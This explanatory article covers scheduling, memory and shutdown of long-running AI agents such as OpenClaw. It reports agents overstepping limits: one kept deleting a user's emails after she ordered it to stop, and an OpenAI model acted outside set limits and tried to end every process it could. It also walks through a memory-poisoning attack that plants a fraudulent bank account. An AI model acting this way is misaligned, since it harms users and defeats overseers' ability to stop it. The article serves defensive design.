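The invoice agent wakes when the manager answers or when a timer for one invoice runs out. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers, also wakes every half hour to check whether anything needs its attention. It carries notes from one wake to the next and can rewrite many of them itself. A sentence that gets into those notes can influence what the agent does weeks later, when nobody has asked it for anything.

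### The gateway and its schedules

Cloudflare's platform waits for messages and timers on the agent's behalf, while OpenClaw's users run their own program, called the gateway, to do this. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each computer has one gateway, which runs all the time and holds the connections to chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The gateway makes no model calls while the agent sleeps. If the gateway crashes, the operating system can restart it.

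An app that asks the gateway to send a message or run the agent must attach an idempotency key. The gateway keeps these keys only briefly, so it treats a late repeat as a new request.

A flaw made public on 3 March 2026 had a similar cause. OpenClaw can receive messages by webhook from Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations host themselves, and a signature on each webhook proves where it came from. GitLab's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026) explains that OpenClaw kept no durable record of the webhooks it had accepted, so it could process a repeated one after a restart or once a time window had passed. An attacker who had captured a message reading "approved, pay it" could have sent it again with its signature still valid. PT Security's *PT-2026-25483* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only users of the Nextcloud Talk connection and that version 2026.2.25 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w*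 (2026) rates its severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, but a duplicate message could do more damage than that score suggests if the agent can spend money.

The gateway also runs scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the gateway stores them in a SQLite database, so they survive a restart, but that a job can start only while the gateway is running. If the computer is off, a 9 a.m. job doesn't run at 9. When the gateway starts again, it gives overdue agent jobs a new time instead of running them all at once. If the computer was only asleep, the gateway merges the ticks it missed, so a laptop that was closed for eight hours doesn't run 16 heartbeats when it opens.

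A user might schedule a one-time job to pay an invoice and report back, only for the gateway to crash while the job is running. If the agent had already begun to deliver its report, OpenClaw disables the job and marks the delivery as unknown, so the user can check before retrying. If the records prove that delivery hadn't started, the job can run again. This rule keeps the user from getting the report twice, but the agent could still pay the invoice twice, because it may have paid just before the crash without having started its report. OpenClaw acknowledges that the rule doesn't guarantee that the effects of other tools happen exactly once.

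The agent can create jobs too. When a user has asked for much the same thing several times, the agent offers to schedule it, restates the task and time in plain words, and waits for the user to agree. It then creates the job and runs it once as a visible test. The new job is active from the start. OpenClaw defends this as the safer choice because the scheduler reports an active job that fails and disables it after repeated errors, whereas nothing monitors a disabled job that is waiting for confirmation. The offer comes from instructions in the model's prompt, so a user who wants to be sure that the agent never schedules anything would need to remove the scheduling tool.

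### Where the assistant keeps its identity and its rules

A Cloudflare agent's identity is an address. In OpenClaw, much of what makes one assistant different from another is text in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the main files:

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Standing instructions, such as "ask before you pay" | At the start of every session |
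| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style | The agent creates or updates it during first-time setup |
| USER.md | The user's preferences and current projects | Every session, within a 4,000-character budget |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts and decisions | Only in the main private session |
| memory/, one file per day | A daily log | The agent should read today's and yesterday's |

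Conversations, schedules and login details are stored outside the workspace, mostly in databases. Copying only the workspace to a new computer therefore preserves the assistant's character and memories, but not its conversations or schedules.

The workspace is also the directory where the agent's file tools operate, so the agent can edit the rules it is supposed to follow unless the user restricts those tools. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private Git repository. If someone commits changes regularly, the user can find out when a strange rule appeared in AGENTS.md and restore an earlier version of the file.

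### One heartbeat

OpenClaw calls the half-hourly wake a heartbeat and runs it as a separate scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The user can write a short checklist for the heartbeat, and the gateway stores the checklist in its database. Suppose the checklist has one line, "Tell me if a supplier is waiting for money", and the next heartbeat is due at 10:00.

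1. The gateway's scheduler reaches the stored time.
2. Before it calls a model, the gateway looks for a reason to skip this heartbeat. It skips if the time is outside the hours the user has set, if the checklist is blank, if the agent is busy, or if it has no private chat in which to reach its owner.
3. Otherwise it sends the model a fixed prompt with the checklist attached. By default this goes into the main conversation, so the model receives the history as well.
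4. The prompt tells the model to follow the checklist, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to answer NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention. The model searches the inbox.
5. If it finds nothing, it answers NO_REPLY and the gateway delivers no message. If a supplier has sent a reminder, it writes an alert, which the gateway sends to the owner.
6. The model can also return a new checklist, which replaces the old one completely. The agent then sleeps until 10:30.

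A blank checklist prevents the model call, but if the checklist is missing, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

A heartbeat is a full agent turn, so the model in step 4 has its tools and could pay the supplier instead of reporting the reminder. If it then returned NO_REPLY, the owner would get no message. The chat history hides such turns, although the stored transcript can still contain them. The lack of a message can therefore mean either that nothing happened or that the model acted without reporting it.

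In an older version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, heartbeat results went to nobody by default, so an agent could act on its own for days without its owner hearing about it. The current version sends alerts to the owner by default and skips the run if it can't reach an owner. The older version also kept the checklist in a workspace file, HEARTBEAT.md. The checklist is now in the database, so the workspace's Git history no longer records changes to it.

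### What 48 wakes a day cost

A 30-minute interval means 48 wakes a day. If each takes 20,000 input tokens, the agent reads 960,000 tokens a day before it has done anything useful. The true number depends mainly on how much of the conversation goes along. OpenClaw gives about 100,000 tokens for a run with the full history and 2,000 to 5,000 for one in a fresh session. At $4 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for uncached input to Claude Opus 5.5, the daily totals are:

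| Tokens per wake | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (full history) | 4,800,000 | $19.20 |
| 20,000 (assumed) | 960,000 | $3.84 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 (fresh session) | 96,000 to 240,000 | $0.38 to $0.96 |

These figures assume one model call per wake, but a heartbeat that searches an inbox needs at least two. A one-hour cache would considerably lower the cost of the full history.

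If one supplier sends one reminder a day, the agent finds nothing on 47 of its 48 wakes. A webhook from the mail server would wake the agent only for the message, and as soon as it arrived. With heartbeats, a reminder that arrives at a random time waits 15 minutes on average. Polling makes more sense when nothing would trigger a message, such as when a payment is late. Restricting heartbeats to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. would reduce the 48 wakes to 26.

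The settings that save tokens also remove instructions from the model's context, so the agent acts unsupervised with fewer of its rules. A fresh session leaves out the conversation, including any instructions the user typed there. Another option, called light context, skips the workspace's startup files, so the heartbeat would also lack a rule such as "ask before you pay" in AGENTS.md.

### A sentence that outlives its source

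An instruction hidden in an email can normally mislead an agent only while the email is in its context. Stored notes remove that limit. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what it has saved to disk, and by default OpenClaw also runs a background process, called dreaming, that distils useful material from the daily logs into MEMORY.md. Suppose someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox writes that future payments should go to a new bank account:

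1. On Monday the assistant reads the email and notes the account number in its daily log.
2. Later that week, dreaming copies the number into MEMORY.md.
3. The user recognises the email as fraud and deletes it. The note stays.
4. The following Monday a genuine invoice arrives. The assistant reads its memory and pays into the wrong account.

On the second Monday, the invoice is real and the user's request is harmless, so a filter for suspicious incoming text would find nothing. Ding and colleagues likewise argue that poisoned memory in general can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, and that checking the current prompt doesn't help because the harm is already in the stored state. Even without an attacker, if the assistant misreads an honest email, the misreading lasts just as long.

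Heartbeats make the problem worse because they cause the assistant to reread its notes without a request from the user. Suppose the model acts on a planted sentence in one out of 100 readings. An assistant that reads its memory once a week has a 1 per cent chance of acting on the sentence that week. With 48 heartbeats a day, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38 per cent, after one day and 97 per cent after a week. These figures overstate the risk because they treat the readings as independent. A model that ignores the sentence at 10:00 will probably ignore it at 10:30 if little else has changed. But the conversation around the sentence does change, and the user may be asleep for a third of the readings.

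A sentence in the heartbeat checklist would be even more dangerous. The gateway attaches the checklist to every heartbeat, and the prompt includes an instruction to follow it. Because the model can rewrite the checklist during a heartbeat, an email it reads at 10:00 could in principle affect its instructions for 10:30.

If OpenClaw's records mark MEMORY.md or USER.md as untrusted because of where its text came from, OpenClaw leaves the file out of the context it loads automatically and logs a warning. This can stop the fraud at step 4, provided that the mark stays with the text from the email through the daily log and the summary. But OpenClaw leaves out the whole file, so one untrusted line in MEMORY.md can remove everything else in it, including any rules the user has put there. A user who doesn't read the log might not notice.

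### An instruction that disappears

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had the opposite problem in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it, with a screenshot. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the summary had lost her instruction. The agent started running commands to clear out old email. In the screenshot, the commands continue while Yue writes to the agent four times between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., first asking what it is doing and then telling it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

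The screenshot is good evidence that the agent carried on after Yue objected, but weaker evidence for the cause, which is her own diagnosis. An older version of OpenClaw's *Compaction* says the program saves its summaries in the session's file, so she could have checked whether the summary kept the instruction, but the posts that Willison quotes don't include it. The outcome is also a little uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails, and a command in the screenshot refers to moving them to the trash, from which people can often recover them.

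Her explanation is plausible, though, because the email agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment failed in the same way. A lost instruction would also explain why Yue had no warning. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the assistant had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. This fault wouldn't appear with a small inbox if the conversation never got long enough to need a summary.

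Before compaction, OpenClaw can give the model a silent turn to save notes to disk. This preserves an instruction only if the model recognises it as worth saving. In VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a maintainer of the project recommends that users put lasting rules in AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md from the start, because compaction doesn't change those files.

That is sound advice, but a rule can be safe on disk and still not reach the model:

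- If MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw shortens the copy it gives the model. A rule in the missing part has no effect, although the user can open the file and read it there.
- OpenClaw's instructions are to load MEMORY.md only in the main private session. In a group chat, the agent would work without the rules in it.
- A heartbeat with light context skips the startup files.
- A rule in the heartbeat checklist disappears if the model writes a new checklist and forgets to copy it.

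Even a rule that reaches the model is only text, which the model may not follow. VelvetShark makes this point too, and recommends permission gates and limits on tools for anything that matters. If Yue's agent could have read her email but needed confirmation outside the conversation to move or delete it, losing the instruction would have caused, at worst, an error message.

### Six questions about a stored sentence

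Ding and colleagues suggest examining each piece of stored state along six axes. The false bank account in MEMORY.md does badly on all of them:

| Axis | Question | The note about the bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | Nothing; nobody at the company confirmed the change |
| Scope | For which users, tasks, tools and times does it apply? | It concerns one supplier, but the model receives it in every private session |
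| Mutability | Can someone revise it, replace it, lock it or let it expire? | Anyone with access to the file can change it, and it has no expiry date |
| Provenance | Which source, time and processing produced it? | An email, a daily log and a summary, none of which the note mentions |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo it, along with whatever followed from it? | Git can restore the file but can't recover the payment |
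| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | It is a supplier's unverified claim, which the agent treats as an instruction |

A system that finds the note quickly and quotes it accurately would pay the thief, even though it would do well in an ordinary memory test.

The survey treats an agent's triggers, the conditions that determine when it acts on its own initiative, as stored state, so the same questions apply to a schedule. Suppose the user once agreed to "check for unpaid invoices every morning and settle them", and has since changed jobs. The schedule would still run, because it had authority when the user agreed to it and its scope never included an end date. Deleting the assistant's memories wouldn't remove the schedule, because OpenClaw stores the two separately. An operator cleaning up after a fraud like the one above has to check the schedules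 and the heartbeat checklist as well as the memory files.

Few researchers work on this kind of repair, as the survey's count of published works showed. Ding and colleagues respond with a test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It gives a system a series of events, takes a snapshot of the stored state, and scores whether the required changes and repairs are there, rather than grading the agent's answers. For the fraudulent email, such a test could check whether the account number was also gone from every note based on the email.

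The protocol is still a pilot. It illustrates which necessary fields are missing from the software that developers use to give agents a memory. This is useful because an outside checker can't trace a bad payment to the email behind it if the memory system doesn't expose where a note came from. But a system can have a field for provenance and ignore it when it acts, so having the fields wouldn't show that an agent is safe. The pilot also can't show how often stored text leads real assistants to do harm. The survey lists running the protocol on real systems as future work.

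## Stopping an agent that is built to restart

Suppose the company learns on the second day of the invoice agent's wait that the $500 invoice is fake. An administrator finds the server where the agent last ran and kills its process. This doesn't stop the agent, because a recovery system can't distinguish a killed process from a crashed one and restarts the agent in either case. On Temporal, the Service has the log and will give the next task to another worker. On Cloudflare, the next message or alarm starts a new instance.

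Killing the agent's process can lead to an extra payment, because Temporal retries a payment whose result hasn't reached the log. The administrator therefore has to record the stop where the recovery system will read it, or revoke something the agent needs to act, such as its access to the bank.

### Five operations that people call stopping

| Operation | What it does | What it leaves in place |
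|---|---|---|
| Ending a process | Clears the agent's working memory | The saved state, the timers and the recovery system |
| Pausing a run | Prevents new steps until someone lifts the pause | Steps in progress, timers and credentials |
| Requesting cancellation | Tells the agent's code to clean up and finish | Whatever the code fails to handle |
| Terminating a run | Marks the run as closed, with no cleanup | Steps in progress and everything half-finished |
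| Revoking authority | Makes outside services refuse the agent's requests | The agent itself, which may keep running and trying |

Vendors use "pause" differently. In Temporal, a pause stops an existing run from making progress. Hatchet is another engine for background tasks. According to its *Pausing Workflows*, pausing a workflow prevents new runs from starting but lets current ones continue. An administrator who paused the invoice workflow in Hatchet would block tomorrow's invoices, but the fake invoice already in progress could still go through.

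Companies also tend to assume that a stopped agent does nothing. Khan, who tested how five frameworks resume, calls this the barrier assumption in *Stop Means Stop* (2026). The assumption is that while a run is paused for approval, cancelled or timed out, none of the actions that the stop should block take place. He tested this with small programs that call no model, and reports that it fails in several independently designed frameworks.

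### What Temporal and Restate do with unfinished work

Cancelling a run in Temporal requests that it stop. According to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*, the Service delivers the request to the control code, which can undo earlier steps before closing the run, but the developer has to write that cleanup. A running activity receives the request only if it sends heartbeats, which in Temporal are progress reports to the Service, not half-hourly wakes as in OpenClaw. An activity that sends none keeps running until it finishes.

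Termination closes the run immediately, even if a bug has blocked the code or no worker is available. But according to a reply in the Temporal community forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server doesn't notify the workers, so tasks already running continue. A payment activity could move $500 after the run has closed.

Restate has a similar pair of operations, which Restate's *Managing Invocations* calls cancel and kill:

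| | Temporal: cancel | Temporal: terminate | Restate: cancel | Restate: kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup code | Runs | Doesn't run | Runs | Doesn't run |
| Step in progress | Continues unless it sends heartbeats and responds | Continues on its worker | Finishes, then the code gets an error | No guarantee about its effects |
| Timer the run is waiting for | Ends | Can no longer wake the run | Ends | Ends with the run |
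| Child runs | Receive the request too | Terminated by default | Receive the request first | Stop too |

Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lets developers change the default for what happens to a child run when its parent closes. The policy can terminate the child, send it a cancellation request, or abandon it, which leaves it running. A developer might choose "abandon" so that a sub-agent can finish a long job. If the company later stops the parent, that sub-agent keeps running.

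In Restate, the exceptions depend on how the code made the call. A handler can wait for another handler's result, or it can send a one-way or delayed call and continue without waiting. Restate treats one-way and delayed calls as detached, so they run in full even if someone cancels or kills the run that sent them. If the invoice agent waits three days by sleeping inside its handler, cancelling the handler ends the wait, but if it has already sent itself a delayed call for the third day, the call still arrives.

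Cancellation can also trigger actions. In Restate's sample code, the handler responds to a cancellation by refunding the payment. If the cancellation arrives just before the payment step, the payment never happens, but the handler still calls the refund function. That function therefore has to be harmless when there was no payment.

### A pause doesn't stop the clock

While a Temporal run is paused, the Service starts no new steps for it, but Temporal's *Workflow Pause* explains that timers keep counting and the Service stores any Signals that arrive. Suppose the administrator pauses the invoice agent on the second day. The manager, who doesn't know about the fraud, approves the invoice on the third day, and the agent's deadline passes on the seventh. When someone lifts the pause on the tenth day, the code receives both the approval and the expired deadline, and it will pay on the week-old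 approval unless it checks the deadline first.

If a company cancels a paused run, the cancellation takes effect only after someone lifts the pause. Lifting the pause also activates the waiting approval, so the developer has to make sure the approval can't start a payment before the code handles the cancellation. Terminating the paused run avoids this problem but skips the cleanup.

Activities already in progress continue during a pause, and Temporal doesn't show when the last one has finished. Operators have to enable the pause feature before they can use it. A pause applies to one run at a time and doesn't extend to child runs, so a company with 10,000 invoice agents would need a script ready before an emergency.

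### Stopping the invoice agent on the second day

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a shutdown controller for agents under test. It works from a record of everything each agent has started or delegated, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. With a similar record, the company could stop the invoice agent like this:

| Step | What the company does | What could happen without it |
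|---|---|---|
| Block new wakes | Store incoming messages without starting the agent, and disable its schedules | The manager clicks the approval link, and the agent wakes and pays |
| Stop active work | Cancel the run, and terminate it if it doesn't respond | A model call in progress ends in a payment request |
| Revoke credentials | Have the bank reject the agent's payment token | A leftover script or a second copy of the agent pays |
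| Stop sub-agents | Stop each one and disable its schedules | A sub-agent sends the supplier a payment date |
| Handle outside jobs | Cancel them, and divert their replies to storage | A document scanner reports back the next morning and wakes the agent |
| Reconcile effects | Compare the intended payments with the bank statement | The company believes it stopped a payment that had already gone out |
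| Preserve the log | Export it and suspend automatic deletion | Nobody can find out why the agent accepted the invoice |

The order of these steps matters. If the company stops the work before it blocks new wakes, a message can restart the agent in between. If it compares payments before it revokes the credentials, another payment can go out during the comparison. But if it revokes all access at once, the cleanup routine can't ask the bank for a refund. The company could immediately withdraw permission to make payments and leave permission to view them and request refunds until the cleanup is done.

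Deleting an agent's schedules may not stop it, because its code can create new ones. The sample agent in Cloudflare's guide to long-running agents creates its schedules in its start-up code, so if an administrator deletes them, the agent recreates them the next time a message wakes it. The sample also polls slow outside jobs, such as video generation, by scheduling the next check at the end of each one, with no limit on the number of checks. If the administrator deletes the schedule while a check is waiting for the outside service, the check creates a new one when the reply comes. To keep the agent stopped, the system needs a saved "stopped" status. The code that passes messages to the agent has to read this status before passing any on, and the agent's handlers have to read it before they act or schedule more work.

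Outside jobs that call back need similar care. The same sample agent gives a testing service a web address to contact when it finishes, then goes to sleep. When the result arrives, the handler updates the task without checking whether anyone has stopped the project. Rejecting messages that arrive after a stop would also be a mistake, because a late reply from the bank may be the only evidence that the money moved. Storing each message for a person to read is safer.

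An agent's credentials may be stored in several places. If the platform keeps tokens outside the sandbox, as Managed Agents does, the company has fewer copies to find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. An administrator could then cut off sub-agents' access without a complete list of them. But a service accepts a copied credential until the revocation reaches it, and the revocation doesn't affect credentials that the agent got some other way.

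Deleting old records can destroy evidence that an investigator might need. Cloudflare's sample agent has a nightly routine that deletes records of finished background workflows after a week. Restate lets operators purge finished runs to free disk space, but it uses their records to recognise repeated requests. If someone purges the fake invoice's run and the mail system then delivers the invoice again, Restate could accept it as new.

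### What to check before restarting

*Safe AI Evaluation* requires a checked configuration before a restart and a review of any saved state that the agent will reuse. For the invoice agent, the review should answer at least these questions:

- Does every intended payment have a known result?
- Which messages arrived during the stop, and should the agent still act on them? Someone should withdraw the manager's approval of the fake invoice at the approval service, because an old checkpoint can make a used or withdrawn approval look valid.
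- Did the cause of the problem survive in the agent's notes, schedules or instructions? If the fake supplier's account number is still in memory, the next invoice may go there.
- Which deadlines passed during the stop?
- Does the new code fit the old record? Restate can resume a run on a newer version of the code, but if the sequence of steps has changed, replay fails.

The restart command also determines whether completed work is repeated. Restate's "restart as new" resends the original request and keeps none of the earlier progress, so every operation runs again. If the first run had paid an invoice, the new one would pay it again unless the bank recognised the idempotency key. In Restate's sample code, that key is a payment ID, a random value tied to the run, so the new run would probably use a different one. "Restart from prefix" keeps a chosen part of the journal, which can include the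 completed payment.

### OpenAI's pause of an internal deployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a deployment that the company paused. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. It paused this access because, while pursuing its tasks, the model had acted outside limits the company had set, and existing tests hadn't revealed that it would.

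Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further, partly because its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It also gave users a better view of what a session had done and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

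OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, which timed out before it took effect. That might not count as low severity if judged by the attempt rather than the outcome. OpenAI gives no detection rate and notes that the model doesn't necessarily repeat the same actions in a replay. OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention by 20 July, several weeks after access returned. This is OpenAI's own account of limited internal use, so it shows that such a monitor can be useful but not how reliable it is.

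### Why a monitor has to remember earlier wakes

A harmful pattern can consist entirely of permitted actions. Suppose a company lets its agent pay bills of up to $100 without approval, and the agent wakes every half hour. If a misread instruction leads it to pay one $100 bill at each wake, it spends $4,800 in a day. A check on individual payments approves all 48, and so does a monitor that loses its record each time a new process starts. The monitor needs its own durable record, linked to the agent's permanent identity. It should also read the event log, because compaction may have removed earlier payments from the model's context. If Continue-As-New has split the history, the monitor has to follow the agent from one run to the next.

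Monitoring an agent gets expensive if the monitor rereads the full sequence of actions after each new one. If each action adds 1,000 tokens, the monitor processes about 500 million tokens over 1,000 actions, which costs about $2,000 at $4 per million tokens without caching. The monitor could read a summary instead, but a summary can lose the detail that connects two actions.

False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor wrongly pauses one action in 1,000 and the errors are independent, a run of 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one needless pause. An agent working overnight could then lose hours waiting for its user to wake up. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less. Letting the user continue a paused session makes false alarms less disruptive, but because the user also wants the task finished, they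 may approve too quickly.

### Permission that runs out

All the methods so far require someone to act to stop the agent. A lease ends the agent's permission at a set time unless someone or something renews it, so the agent also stops if its operators lose contact with it. The service that receives the agent's requests has to check the expiry time, because a malfunctioning agent may fail to do so.

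A shorter lease stops an unwanted agent sooner, but it also means that a shorter outage of the renewal service can stop healthy agents. Suppose leases last an hour and agents renew them every 20 minutes, with renewal times spread evenly. An agent can run for up to an hour after the company stops renewing its lease. If the renewal service fails, each agent has between 40 and 60 minutes left, so a 45-minute outage stops a quarter of the agents and an outage of more than an hour stops them all. With five-minute leases, an unwanted agent stops within five minutes, but a five-minute outage stops every agent.

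A sleeping agent can't renew a lease. Another program could renew it automatically, but then an expired lease would show only that this program had failed. It makes more sense to let the lease expire during the three-day wait and have the agent request a new one when it wakes, so the company can refuse before the agent does anything. If people have to approve each renewal, 10,000 agents with weekly renewals would require 2,000 approvals every working day, and few of them would involve much thought.

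A budget limits how much an agent can do rather than how long it can continue. If the payment service allows the invoice agent $600 a week, it will refuse when a restored agent tries to pay $500 a second time. The service has to keep the running total outside the agent's checkpoint, or restoring the agent would reset it. Budgets also stop legitimate work. The same limit would block a genuine $200 invoice that week, and an agent with a limit on model calls may run out after paying an invoice but before filing the receipt.

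### Permissions in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds these limits into the program that runs the agent. The model can learn new skills, write tools and start child agents, but none of this expands its access to existing resources. That access comes from capabilities, which are records of what a process may do with a particular resource. A capability can expire or allow only a fixed number of uses, and a child can't receive more permissions than its parent has.

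For process *p* and request *r*, Zhang defines the condition for going ahead as:

OpAdmit(*p*, *r*) ≡ live(*p*) ∧ cap(*C*_p, *r*) ∧ ceiling(*M*_p, *r*) ∧ policyOrHuman(*p*, *r*) ∧ budget(*p*, *r*) ∧ primitive(*r*)

The system allows a request only if the process is live, its set of capabilities *C*_p covers the request, and the request is within the limits *M*_p set for the current task. A fixed policy or a person must also allow the request, the budget must have room for it, and it must go through one of the system's controlled operations. Making any one of these conditions false stops the request. If the company revokes the invoice agent's payment capability on the second day, the agent can't make the payment, even with the manager's approval on the third day.

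The system checks permissions again just before it contacts an outside service, and revocations override whatever permissions a checkpoint contains. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action happened, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action automatically. A supervised task then waits for someone to look at it, whereas a Temporal activity runs again by default. Waiting avoids some duplicate payments, but it may delay a task that could have recovered by itself.

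Budgets in Agent libOS cover resources such as tool calls, tokens and processor time, but not money. A child agent's use also counts against its parent's budget, so an agent can't get around a limit by creating more agents. Before a model call, the system reserves the most tokens the call could use, so an agent with 50,000 tokens left can't start a call that might need 60,000, even if the call would have used only 10,000.

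In 33 scripted tests, the full system carried out none of the forbidden actions. When Zhang removed the rule that limits permissions in forked processes, the system carried out one. With a simple wrapper around the tools, 20 of the 29 actions carried out were unauthorised. Zhang wrote both the system and the tests, and deliberately left protections out of the wrapper, so the comparison mostly confirms that those protections work as he intended. Another 12 runs with a real model were all safe, but they used only one model and a few tasks.

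These checks cover only actions that the system controls. If the agent is allowed to run an ordinary program, that program can use the computer's own permissions and bypass them, so Zhang recommends stronger isolation for such programs. A malicious invoice could still lead the model to make a harmful payment that its permissions allow.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already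 covered by EU safety rules. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. If a recruitment agent sleeps between job applications, a button that only ends its process would arguably not meet the requirement, because the next application would wake the agent.
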